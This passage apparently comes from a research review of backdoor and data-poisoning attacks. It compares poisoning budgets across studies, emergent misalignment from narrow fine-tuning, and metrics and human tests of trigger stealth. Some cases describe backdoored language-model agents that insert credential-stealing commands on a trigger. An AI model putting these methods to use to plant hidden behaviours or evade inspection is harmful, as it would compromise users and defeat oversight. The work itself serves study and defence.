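A likely explanation is that the poisoned conversations teach the model to add the extra command, and the benign ones teach it when to leave the command out. With too few benign examples, the model adds the command almost all the time, even without the trigger. The ASR is then near 100%, but the attack has mostly failed to create a backdoor, which should activate only when the trigger is present.

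The study's accuracy score could miss malicious commands produced on ordinary requests, because it checks only whether the intended command is present. On triggered requests, over 95% of the malicious commands appeared alongside the intended one. If the same held for ordinary requests, a model could upload credentials nearly every time and still score well.

The result comes from one four-billion-parameter model, one trigger and one target behaviour. The turning point, near equal numbers of benign and poisoned examples, may differ in other settings, especially where the two kinds of example are less alike than these near-identical pairs.

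### Whether narrow training spreads

Fine-tuning a language model on one kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in other ways, an effect known as emergent misalignment. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. If backdoor training had the same effect, an attacker who wanted one hidden behaviour could get a generally harmful model that ordinary tests would expose.

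Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that mixing in harmless data mostly prevents misaligned answers to ordinary prompts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers to a standard set of general questions were misaligned, and its TruthfulQA score matched the original model's. When they reworded the questions to mention the sea, which nobody had designed as a trigger, some answers were misaligned, including 8.7% of the replies to a user who felt bored on a fishing trip.

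The prompt's format had a much larger effect when the training data mixed insecure code with ordinary conversations. With up to 90% insecure code in the mixture, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned under the standard test. When a system prompt asked for answers as Python strings, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code. The models gave harmful answers on subjects far beyond programming, but mainly when the prompt looked like their training data. Neither clean accuracy nor an ASR that counted only insecure code would detect these answers.

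The training context also affects how far a behaviour spreads. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned 120 models to show one of four habits, such as mentioning goblins or writing code that passes only the visible tests. Each model learned its habit under a single system prompt. They scored the result as

narrowness = strength of the habit under the training prompt − average strength under other prompts

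leaving out prompts that asked for the habit. Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while some learned under more distinctive prompts stayed put. The more a prompt's internal representation differed from the model's default before training, the narrower the result tended to be. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

By this account, a trigger that resembles everyday context should be harder to contain than a strange one. However, Zhao and colleagues used no training examples under other prompts, so their models were never trained to behave normally elsewhere. SilentCall's trigger was an ordinary date, yet with enough benign examples the backdoor rarely fired without it. A low narrowness score can also mean that the model barely learned the habit, so papers also need to report the habit's strength under the training prompt.

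A backdoor can also spread to tasks that the attacker never chose. *The Ripple Effect* (2025) planted backdoors in language models while training them to sort news by topic. ASR was above 99%, and accuracy without the trigger matched that of clean models. The study then adapted the models to four other classification tasks. Most of them put triggered inputs into a single class, even though the new task had different labels. On a task that sorts encyclopedia entries by type, close to 100% of triggered inputs went into a single class. Models whose original target label was "Business" mainly assigned them to "Company", and those with "Sports" mainly assigned them to "Athlete". Someone who adapts such a model could get these errors whenever the trigger happens to occur in their data.

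## Counting poisoned data as a share or as a number

Researchers describe the amount of poisoned data in two ways:

Poisoning rate = poisoned samples ÷ all training samples

Poison count = number of poisoned samples

Anyone who knows the size of the training set can convert the share of poisoned data into a number, or the number into a share. In CIFAR-10, a rate of 0.1% means 50 of the 50,000 training images. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, it means 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. An attacker could alter 50 images by hand, but would need a program to write 155,000 documents.

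The count indicates how much work the attacker has to do, and the rate indicates how easily someone could come across the result. If a reviewer inspects m samples at random, the chance that at least one is poisoned is

1 − (1 − poisoning rate)^m

If 150 images in CIFAR-10 are poisoned, a rate of 0.3%, a reviewer who looks at 1,000 images has a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned image. If 250 documents out of 260 million are poisoned, a reviewer who looks at 1,000 documents has about a 0.1% chance of seeing one.

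### What the rate is a share of

Poisoning rates for language models depend on whether a paper counts tokens or documents. Suppose 250 poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens each are added to a corpus of 260 billion tokens, and an ordinary document has 500 tokens. The poisoned documents make up 0.00016% of the tokens but only 0.00005% of the documents.

The poisoning rate also depends on how much of each poisoned sample is counted. In the language-switching experiments of Souly and colleagues, each poisoned sample was 2,048 tokens long, but only the trigger and the 300 tokens after it differed from the original text. Counting only those tokens would make the rate about seven times lower.

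At high rates, researchers also have to state whether the total includes the poisoned samples. Pallakonda and colleagues used equal numbers of poisoned and clean conversations in their main experiment, so the poisoned data was 50% of the training set, or 100% of the clean data.

### The ceiling on clean-label attacks

A clean-label attacker can only poison samples that already belong to the target class, so the poisoning rate can't exceed that class's share of the data. With K equally common classes, the maximum rate is 1/K.

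| Dataset | Training images | Classes | Images per class | Highest clean-label rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10 | 5,000 | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 100 | 500 | 1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 | 200 | 500 | 0.5% |

A comparison at 5% on CIFAR-100 therefore has to leave out clean-label attacks with a single target. Even at rates these attacks can reach, the same rate can cover very different shares of the target class. A clean-label attack at 1% uses 500 images on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but they are a tenth of the target class in CIFAR-10 and all of it in CIFAR-100, so the CIFAR-100 network is trained on no unmarked images of that class. Neither the rate nor the count shows this difference, so clean-label results should also include the poisoned share of the target class.

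### The same number of documents for small and large models

According to Souly and colleagues, earlier work on pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption the attacker needs more poisoned documents for each new generation of models. They tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough instead.

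Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch to produce gibberish after a trigger. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model size and corpus, with corpora of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and repeated every run with three seeds, for a total of 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 models.

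The attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250 or 500, regardless of model or corpus size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues report that this is 0.00016% of the largest corpus. It is 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model. The table applies the same calculation to four of the combinations.

| Model | Corpus | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Result |
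|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 6 billion tokens | 100 | 0.0028% | Failure |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 250 | 0.0035% | Success |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 100 | 0.00006% | Failure |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 250 | 0.00016% | Success |

The attack in the first row failed even though its poisoning rate was 17 times higher than that of the attack in the last row, which succeeded. This strongly suggests that the poisoning rate does not decide the outcome.

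The required number of poisoned documents may not be exactly constant. Souly and colleagues tested no counts between 100 and 250, so the minimum could be 101 documents for the smallest corpus and 250 for the largest, a 2.5-fold increase while the corpus grew 43-fold. At that pace, a corpus of 26 trillion tokens, a hundred times the largest one tested, would need roughly 750 documents, compared with 25,000 if the required share of the corpus were fixed. The practical conclusion is the same whether the number is constant or grows this slowly, provided that the trend continues beyond 13 billion parameters, which these experiments can't establish.

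### Changing the clean data but not the model

In their main experiment, Souly and colleagues trained the largest models on the largest corpora. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which could hide any diluting effect of the extra clean text, so the researchers also ran tests that kept the model the same.

Researchers took three copies of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of its original training. They then trained each copy on batches that contained only poisoned samples, using the same learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. All three copies reached a high attack success rate (ASR) for language switching after four batches, although the last had already been trained on about four times as much clean text as the first.

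Four batches contain 4,096 samples, far more than 250. The targets differ, but the way the samples were packed into batches may also have raised the number. When Souly and colleagues mixed poisoned and clean data at overall poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, ASR depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, but the model needed more of them when each batch contained more. A model updates its weights once per batch, so 100 poisoned samples affect only one update if they share a batch, but 100 updates if each is in a different batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of updates on poisoned data. If this unconfirmed explanation is right, the number of poisoned samples predicts ASR well only when they are spread across batches.

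They also fine-tuned two finished chat models. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with compliance with harmful requests as the target behaviour, they varied the total number of samples from 1,000 to 100,000. The poison count largely determined the ASR. They summarised the results with a fitted formula, where N is the poison count and n the total number of samples:

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^N)

By this formula, an ASR of 80% takes about 30 poisoned samples out of 1,000 and about 34 out of 100,000. The formula is only a rough guide, since the ASR it predicts can never exceed 86%, and one of Souly and colleagues' models reached 96%. They warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

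For every poisoned sample in the experiment, the training set also included a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. Runs with more poison therefore also had more examples of when not to comply, so the results can't separate the effect of more poison from the effect of more refusals.

In the other fine-tuning test, GPT-3.5-turbo learned to switch to German. ASR passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples in total. Fifty samples are 5% of the smallest set and 0.05% of the largest.

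The learning rate had a much larger effect than this hundredfold change in clean data. With 1,000 samples, lowering OpenAI's learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned samples needed for an ASR of 80% from 20 to 90. For Llama, poisoned samples worked best when they were scattered throughout fine-tuning. When they came at the end, 100 were enough but 20 were not, and they had little effect there if the learning rate fell steadily during training. A poison count measured under one training procedure therefore may not carry over to another.

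### When a thousand examples are needed

Pallakonda and colleagues tested the same idea on their credential-stealing agent. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model 161 times, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned conversations and 795 to 3,181 ordinary ones. They counted a backdoor as installed if its ASR reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations reached that threshold, even when those conversations made up almost half of the training set. Runs commonly reached it from about 1,000 poisoned conversations.

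They conclude that the count matters and the share does not. In support, they report that grouping the runs by share gives no steady trend:

| Poisoned share of the training set | Runs | Installed backdoors | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| 15–25% | 29 | 2 | 7% |
| 25–35% | 48 | 22 | 46% |
| 35–45% | 17 | 6 | 35% |
| 45–55% | 25 | 12 | 48% |
| 55–65% | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| 65–100% | 4 | 4 | 100% |

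That description is too strong. Success rises with the share from 0% to 100%, apart from one dip that chance could easily produce in groups of 48 and 17 runs. This rise doesn't prove that the share matters, because runs with a larger share usually also had a larger count. The failures at counts below 750 are better evidence that the count matters.

Even those failures could have come from too few weight updates, because every run went through its data twice and smaller training sets therefore led to fewer updates. The model made about 97 updates with 750 poisoned and 795 ordinary conversations, and about 261 with 1,000 poisoned and 3,181 ordinary ones. If a backdoor needs a minimum number of updates, as Souly and colleagues suggest, more ordinary data could even have helped to install it. The amount of ordinary data also varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in their fine-tuning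 tests. The sweep is consistent with their finding but adds only moderate support.

There is also no count above which the attack reliably works. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 ordinary conversations, four runs with different seeds had ASRs of 23.1%, 88.6%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Two of them fell below the 90% threshold for success, one by only 1.4 points. A single run near the boundary is therefore weak evidence of how much poisoned data an attack needs.

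It is unclear why this backdoor needed about 1,000 examples when GPT-3.5-turbo learned to switch languages with only 50 to 90. The trigger may be part of the reason. Three strange Latin-sounding words are easy to notice, but Pallakonda and colleagues' model had to distinguish dates in 2026 from dates in earlier years, in conversations that otherwise began identically. Their threshold for success was also higher, and their training changed only a small set of added weights.

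### When 250 documents have no measurable effect

Hu and colleagues put poisoned documents into a model's pretraining data, then trained the model further on clean data to become an agent. They poisoned 0.1% of tokens for the agent scores given earlier, but also tried much smaller amounts. The table shows Pass@32 (success in at least one of 32 attempts) with the rare string as the trigger. The number of documents in the last row is an estimate from the token count.

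| Parameters | Corpus | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 250 | 0.0003% | 0.0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
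| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

With 250 poisoned documents, the command never appeared. It also never appeared in three further runs that used ordinary file paths as the trigger, including one with the largest model. Hu and colleagues emphasise that the backdoor remained active at a rate of 0.0005%, but their evidence is 14 of 1,000 prompts on one model. The file-path trigger was far stronger at 0.1%, but with 2,500 documents it never produced the command in the finished agents of the two smaller sizes.

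Neither the count nor the share explains the pattern. With 50,000 documents, Pass@32 was 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the three model sizes, and the largest model scored slightly higher with 2,500 documents than with 50,000. Each row is a single training run. When Hu and colleagues trained the largest model with three seeds at a rate of 0.1%, Pass@32 ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, so differences between the low scores could easily be due to chance.

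### Whether the two pretraining results conflict

Poisoning with 250 documents worked in every model that Souly and colleagues tested and in none that Hu and colleagues tested. Document length can explain at most part of this difference. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the other study. But 2,500 of the short documents contain about 500,000 tokens and still had almost no effect.

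The target behaviour probably matters more. Any nonsense is enough for an attack that aims for gibberish, whereas the malicious command has to contain the right address and syntax and appear while the agent is working on an unrelated request. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data.

Souly and colleagues also tested earlier, measuring the gibberish backdoor at the end of pretraining, whereas Hu and colleagues measured theirs after three more stages of training. Later training on clean data can either make a backdoor visible or weaken it. In the run with 0.1% poison in the last row of the table, Pass@32 rose from 0.2% after pretraining to 22.5% after the next stage. Hu and colleagues explain that the model first had to learn the format of a conversation. Souly and colleagues, however, brought the success rate of their language-switching backdoor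 in Pythia almost to zero by training the model to answer German questions in English. No one has tested whether the gibberish backdoor planted by 250 documents would survive the training that turns a model into an agent.

The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. Souly and colleagues claim that the number of poisoned documents needed for a given behaviour barely changes with the size of the corpus. They did not show that 250 documents are enough for every behaviour. To test their claim on malicious commands, researchers would have to find a count that works reliably on one corpus and use it again on a much larger one. Hu and colleagues' small runs can't test the claim because almost all of them failed.

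The most plausible explanation is that harder behaviours need more data, but no experiment has isolated this effect. The studies also differ in their triggers, document styles and success tests. A direct comparison would plant both behaviours in the same model, using documents of the same length, and give it the same further training.

### More poison can make an attack easier to defeat

Without a defence, more poisoned data usually means a higher ASR. Wu and colleagues tested whether this still holds when a defence is used. They ran attacks on CIFAR-10 with 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10% of the training images poisoned (50 to 5,000 images), and applied a range of defences to each.

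For most defences that filter suspicious samples out of the training set, the attack success rate kept rising with the poisoning rate. A filter that misses a fixed share of the poisoned images leaves more behind when there are more in the training set. For example, one that catches 90% would leave 5 out of 50 but 500 out of 5,000.

The pattern was different for four defences that fine-tune the backdoored network on a small set of clean images. With these defences, ASR first rose with the poisoning rate and then dropped sharply, so an attacker who poisoned more images could end up with a weaker backdoor.

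Wu and colleagues studied a clean-label attack to find the reason. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the backdoored network already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning had little to correct and changed the network only slightly. At 10%, the network classified 92% correctly. Fine-tuning then changed its internal activity much more, and the backdoor largely disappeared.

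This explanation may be specific to clean-label attacks. On CIFAR-10, 10% is the highest possible rate for a clean-label attack, and at that rate the attacker has changed every training image of the target class. The network may have failed to learn what that class looks like without the trigger, which could account for most of the seven-point gap. A dirty-label attack at the same rate leaves most images of every class unchanged. Wu and colleagues saw the rise and fall under all four defences, but the example doesn't establish that other attacks have the same cause.

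The best amount of poisoned data for an attack depends on the defence it will face, and the amount that gives the highest attack success rate (ASR) in an undefended model may be a poor choice. Testing a defence at only one poisoning rate can also mislead, because fine-tuning may look much more effective at 10% than at 5%. Wu and colleagues' results at several rates are more informative than any single comparison.

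The choice of which samples to poison also matters when only a few are poisoned. Wu and colleagues compared random selection with three rules based on how confidently a clean network classifies each image. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the methods differed clearly, and random selection and the rule that picks images near a boundary between two classes generally did best. At 10%, most of the methods performed about equally well.

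### What a paper should state about its budget

Two budgets are comparable only if readers can tell what the attacker added and how the model learned from it.

| What to state | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Poison count and size of the full training set | Readers can calculate the rate themselves |
| Unit and average length of a poisoned sample | Two sets of 250 documents can differ eightfold in tokens |
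| Share of the target class, for clean-label attacks | The same rate can cover a tenth of a class or all of it |
| How the attacker chose the samples and where they appear in training | Small budgets are sensitive to both |
| Learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data | They can change the required count several times over |
| Number of ordinary examples that resemble the poisoned ones | They teach the model when to stay silent |
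| Training stage and any defence applied before the test | A backdoor can grow or fade after the poisoning |

Papers should also report the largest number of poisoned examples that failed, the smallest number that worked and the number of seeds at each. Success with one number shows only that it was large enough. The white-square attack on CIFAR-10 had an ASR of 100% with 150 poisoned images, but that result alone doesn't show whether 15 would have been enough.

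## How visible a trigger is to people

Poisoned samples and triggered inputs may have to get past a human inspector. Tests with people take time, so most papers on image attacks compute a score instead. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2019) proposed this early on and defined a trigger's invisibility to people by two similarity scores, one of them LPIPS. The table lists the common measures.

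| Measure | What the tester compares | Range | Trigger is better hidden when the score is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum pixel change | An image and its original | 0 to 255 levels | Lower |
| PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) | An image and its original | 0 decibels (dB) upward | Higher |
| SSIM (structural similarity) | An image and its original | −1 to 1 | Higher |
| LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) | An image and its original | 0 upward | Lower |
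| FID (Fréchet inception distance) | Two sets of images | 0 upward | Lower |
| BRISQUE (an image-quality score) | Nothing, as it needs only one image | Roughly 0 to 100 | Lower |

### Scores that need the original image

The maximum pixel change is the largest difference at any pixel,

max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the original, from 0 to 255, and x′ᵢ its brightness in the triggered image. A Blended trigger with a ratio of 0.2 changes no pixel by more than 0.2 × 255, or 51 levels. The measure ignores how many pixels change.

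PSNR depends on the mean squared error (MSE) over all n pixels:

MSE = Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² ÷ n

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² ÷ MSE)

PSNR rises by 10 dB when the error falls to a tenth, and it is infinite for two identical images. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *IU* that most PSNR values for "invisible" attacks lie between 26 and 34 dB, and they set the threshold for their own attack at 30 dB.

SSIM compares brightness, contrast and pattern within a small window that slides across both images. For each window,

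SSIM = (2μμ′ + C₁)(2c + C₂) ÷ ((μ² + μ′² + C₁)(v + v′ + C₂))

where μ and μ′ are the mean brightnesses of the two windows, v and v′ their variances, and c their covariance. The constants C₁ and C₂, usually about 6.5 and 58.5, keep the result stable in dark or flat areas. The final score is the average over all windows.

For LPIPS, the tester feeds both images to a network trained on photographs, often one called AlexNet, and compares its internal features:

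LPIPS = Σ over layers of the average over positions of ‖w ⊙ (f − f′)‖²

Here f and f′ are the features of the two images at one position, scaled to length one, and w holds a weight for each feature. The weights come from people's judgements of which of two altered images looks more like an original.

### Equal error, unequal visibility

Take a uniform grey image of 32 by 32 pixels with a brightness of 100. One attacker brightens a 3×3 patch by 128 levels, and another brightens the whole image by 12 levels. The mean squared errors are

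patch: 9 × 128² ÷ 1,024 = 144

shift: 1,024 × 12² ÷ 1,024 = 144

so both images have a PSNR of about 26.5 dB. The patch is plain to see. The shift leaves a slightly lighter grey image, which looks normal to anyone who has not seen the original. Both fall within the range that Lin and colleagues give for "invisible" attacks.

The maximum pixel change separates the patch from the uniform shift, at 128 levels for the patch and 12 for the shift. Whether SSIM does depends on where the patch is. With windows of 7×7 pixels, the uniform shift scores 0.99. The patch scores 0.89 in the middle of the image but 0.99 in a corner, because 81 of the 676 windows overlap it in the middle and only 9 do in the corner. Backdoor papers usually put the patch in a corner.

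PSNR also depends on image size. Changing the same nine pixels in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph gives a PSNR of 43 dB, well above the range for invisible attacks, although anyone who looks at the corner can still see a bright square.

PSNR can also be low for a change that people wouldn't notice. Suppose the left half of a 32×32 image is black and the right half is white, and an attacker moves the boundary sideways by one pixel. This changes 32 pixels by 255 levels, so PSNR drops to 15 dB and the maximum pixel change is as large as it can be. Nobody would notice the shift without seeing the original. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) also moves edges, because it warps the image slightly instead of adding a pattern. Nguyen and Tran chose warping because, they argue, people easily spot something that doesn't belong in a picture but are poor at recognising small geometric changes.

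### Scores for sets of images and for single images

FID measures how far apart two sets of images are. The tester runs both sets through a network called Inception, computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the features in each set, and calculates

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

With a single feature, the FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in one set of images, and a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 3 in the other, the FID is 9 + 1 = 10. Because the FID compares whole sets, it cannot show whether any particular image looks odd.

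BRISQUE scores an image without comparing it to the original, so its score is closer to the judgment of a person who sees only the poisoned image. It subtracts the local average brightness from each pixel and divides by the local contrast. In undistorted photographs the resulting values follow a characteristic bell-shaped curve, and noise, blur or compression changes the curve's shape. A model fitted to people's quality ratings converts the shape into a score. Because the score measures quality rather than tampering, it can be good for a sharp photograph of a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it and bad for a clean CIFAR-10 image that is tiny and blurred.

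In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues compared poisoned and clean images by SSIM, FID and BRISQUE. They also used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to score the images for quality, noisiness, naturalness and realism. For most attacks, the poisoned images scored about as well as the clean ones, which Wu and colleagues take as evidence that most attacks are stealthy.

LF, which computes a trigger from smooth, low-frequency patterns, had a notably large FID. Input-Aware, which uses a second network to generate a different trigger for each image, lowered image quality considerably. Neither attack limits how much the triggered image can differ from the original.

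The conclusion about stealth goes too far. Wu and colleagues class 8 of their 20 attacks as visible, including BadNets, so a small difference in quality does not mean that people would miss the trigger. Their FID also reflects differences between classes as well as the trigger, because they compare the poisoned images with clean images of the target class. In a dirty-label attack on "bird", that means comparing marked dogs and trucks with unmarked birds, and the distance would be large even if the mark were invisible. A clean-label attack marks real birds, which gives it an advantage unrelated to its trigger.

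### Published scores that disagree

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, measured LPIPS and SSIM for four attacks. Their BadNets trigger is a white 3×3 square in the bottom right corner, and their Blend trigger is a Hello Kitty picture blended in at a ratio of 0.2.

| Attack | LPIPS, CIFAR-10 | SSIM, CIFAR-10 | LPIPS, Tiny ImageNet | SSIM, Tiny ImageNet |
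|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.018 | 0.942 | 0.107 | 0.937 |
| WaNet | 0.007 | 0.943 | 0.026 | 0.935 |
| Blend | 0.019 | 0.495 | 0.015 | 0.751 |
| Input-Aware | 0.236 | 0.014 | 0.591 | 0.029 |

On CIFAR-10, a solid white square and a slight warp score as equally well hidden on SSIM. Their LPIPS scores differ, but the square's is level with that of the cartoon, which scores far worse on SSIM. On Tiny ImageNet, Blend is the best hidden of the four on LPIPS but only third on SSIM. Input-Aware is by far the most visible on both measures, as Wu and colleagues also found.

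Abad and colleagues cite a rule that people can generally perceive a change when LPIPS exceeds 0.5. By that rule, the only visible trigger in the table is Input-Aware on Tiny ImageNet. The threshold is far too high for triggers like the white square and the cartoon, which both score well below 0.5, even though Chen and colleagues described the cartoon as showing through like a watermark at the same ratio.

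Abad and colleagues nevertheless rely on it when they describe their "alternative triggers" as stealthy. These are computed patterns that differ from the trigger used in training but still make the model give the target label. Their LPIPS stays below 0.29, but on CIFAR-10 their SSIM is only about 0.25, even when no pixel may change by more than 8 levels. This SSIM is hard to explain because, with the usual constants, a change this small can't push a window's SSIM below about 0.29 unless the window is almost black. The scores also barely move when the permitted change rises from 8 levels to 32, so something else probably affected them, perhaps the way the images were scaled.

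Wang, Hasan and colleagues (2026) provide a second set of measurements in *DSBA*. They propose an attack on networks that learn from unlabelled images and compare it with seven others. The table shows five of these eight attacks.

| Attack | SSIM | PSNR | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSBA | 0.992 | 36.8 dB | 0.0042 | 14.4 |
| CTRL (change to image frequencies) | 0.913 | 31.5 dB | 0.0006 | 71.1 |
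| SSLBKD | 0.873 | 16.5 dB | 0.0942 | 115.4 |
| WaNet | 0.776 | 15.3 dB | 0.0751 | 98.0 |
| Xpro2 (photo filter) | 0.584 | 18.9 dB | 0.0432 | 36.1 |

Among the eight attacks, CTRL ranks first by LPIPS, third by SSIM and PSNR, and fifth by FID. The photo filter ranks seventh by SSIM but third by FID, perhaps because it changes a picture's colours but leaves its content natural. A paper that reported only one of these measures could make almost any middle-ranked attack look good or bad.

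The scores for WaNet differ even more between the two studies, so an attack's name is not enough to look up how visible it is. Abad and colleagues give it an SSIM of 0.943 and an LPIPS of 0.007 on CIFAR-10, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 0.776 and 0.075. A PSNR of 15.3 dB corresponds to a typical error of 44 brightness levels per pixel, which is large for an attack known for being hard to see, though the edge example shows how a harmless-looking shift can produce such a PSNR. Differences in image size or warp strength could account for part of the gap between the studies.

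DSBA's training rewards a high SSIM and a small overall change, so its high SSIM shows mainly that the optimisation worked. When Wang and colleagues removed this reward, SSIM fell from 0.992 to 0.292, which would have been the worst of all eight attacks. LPIPS rose only to 0.030, still better than five of the seven competitors. Lin and colleagues likewise penalise their triggers during training, but only when PSNR falls below a chosen value. An attack trained to score well on one measure should be judged by another, and preferably by people.

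### What trained observers noticed

Nguyen and Tran tested whether people could spot triggered images. They picked 25 images at random from GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, made a triggered copy of each, and mixed the copies with the originals. They explained to 40 people how the attack works and what its traces look like, then asked them whether each of the 50 images was genuine, which gave 2,000 answers per attack. They don't report how long people looked at each image.

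The table gives the error rates for five attacks. The last column is a standard index of how well people can tell two kinds of item apart,

d′ = z(share of triggered images flagged) − z(share of clean images flagged)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of zero. The values follow from the pooled error rates.

| Attack | Triggered images taken for genuine | Clean images taken for triggered | All errors | d′ |
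|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% | 2.9 |
| Blended | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% | 3.5 |
| SIG (wave pattern) | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 3.9 |
| ReFool (fake reflection) | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% | 3.1 |
| WaNet | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% | 1.2 |

WaNet is clearly the hardest of the five attacks to spot. Nguyen and Tran add that 38.6% is not far from the 50% expected from random guessing, but this comparison understates what people could see. Someone guessing at random would also reject half of the clean images, while these participants rejected 17.4% of them and were right about 72% of the images overall. The abstract's claim that the test proves WaNet's stealth therefore holds only relative to the other attacks.

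Among the other four attacks, people missed the patch three to six times as often as they missed the Blended, SIG and ReFool triggers. This doesn't fit the usual labels: Wu and colleagues class patches as visible and the other three as invisible. Those three triggers spread over the whole picture, so there is more to notice. The strength of each trigger also matters, and a fainter blend would have fooled more people.

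Traffic signs may also have made WaNet easier to detect than other images would. In the two warped images that people caught most often, a round sign was not quite round and a straight edge was slightly curved. Similar warping would be less obvious in a picture of a dog. On the other hand, Nguyen and Tran used a fairly weak warp, and in their CIFAR-10 tests the attack success rate (ASR) fell when the warp became too weak. As with Chen and colleagues' noise pattern, visibility and ASR have to be measured at the same trigger strength.

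### Finding a poisoned image among thousands

The participants had a much easier task than someone checking a real dataset. They knew there was an attack and what it looked like, half of the images contained the trigger, and the original of every triggered image was in the same set. A person screening training data knows none of this and usually has no original to compare an image with.

To see how much the share of poisoned images matters, suppose a reviewer with the same error rates checks all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, 150 of which are poisoned.

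| Attack | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Share of flagged images that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 137 | 3,041 | 4.3% |
| WaNet | 92 | 8,674 | 1.0% |

The reviewer would find most of the poisoned images in both cases but would also wrongly flag a far larger number of clean ones. At one second per image, the first pass alone would take 14 hours.

Real reviewers would get no warning, so they would flag far fewer clean images but also miss more of the poisoned ones. They would be more likely to notice a trigger that repeats, such as the same white square in 137 pictures. A trigger that differs from image to image avoids this, even if each one is easy to see. A realistic study would give people a large set with a few poisoned images, tell them only to check its quality, and record how many they report and how long they take. Published results of this kind are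 hard to find, so claims that people can't detect an attack rest mostly on the easier test or on similarity scores.

### How natural a poisoned text reads

Text has no counterpart to a change of one brightness level, since any change to a word is visible in principle. What counts is whether a reader would find it odd. Three automatic measures compare the poisoned text with the original:

- Perplexity increase: the perplexity of the poisoned text under some language model, minus that of the original.
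- Added grammar errors: the number of errors that a grammar checker finds in the poisoned text, minus the number in the original.
- Semantic similarity: the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers that represent the meanings of the texts, where 1 means the same direction.

Perplexity has the same weakness as PSNR because it averages over the whole text. Suppose a ten-token sentence has a perplexity of 50, and the attacker inserts "cf", to which the language model gives a probability of 1 in 100,000. If the other probabilities stay the same, perplexity doubles to about 100. In a 200-token review with the same starting perplexity, the insertion raises it only to about 52, though a reader who reaches the word will find it just as strange.

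Grammar checkers and perplexity also don't detect when a fluent trigger is repeated across many texts. Yang and colleagues' sentence about watching a film with friends at a nearby cinema has no errors and sounds like something a reviewer might write, but it becomes suspicious when a hundred reviews contain it word for word.

Semantic similarity can be high even when the meaning that matters for the task has changed. "I like this film" and "I don't like this film" share a subject and almost all their words, but a sentiment classifier should give them opposite labels. A clean-label attack that flipped the meaning in this way would leave the text with the wrong label.

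Gupta and colleagues separate these aspects in their evaluation of BITE, which inserts or replaces ordinary words until some of them become strongly associated with the target label. They judge poisoned texts on four points:

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Naturalness | How natural the text reads by itself |
| Suspicion | How suspicious it looks when mixed with clean training data |
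| Semantic similarity | How much of the original meaning remains |
| Label consistency | Whether the original label is still correct |

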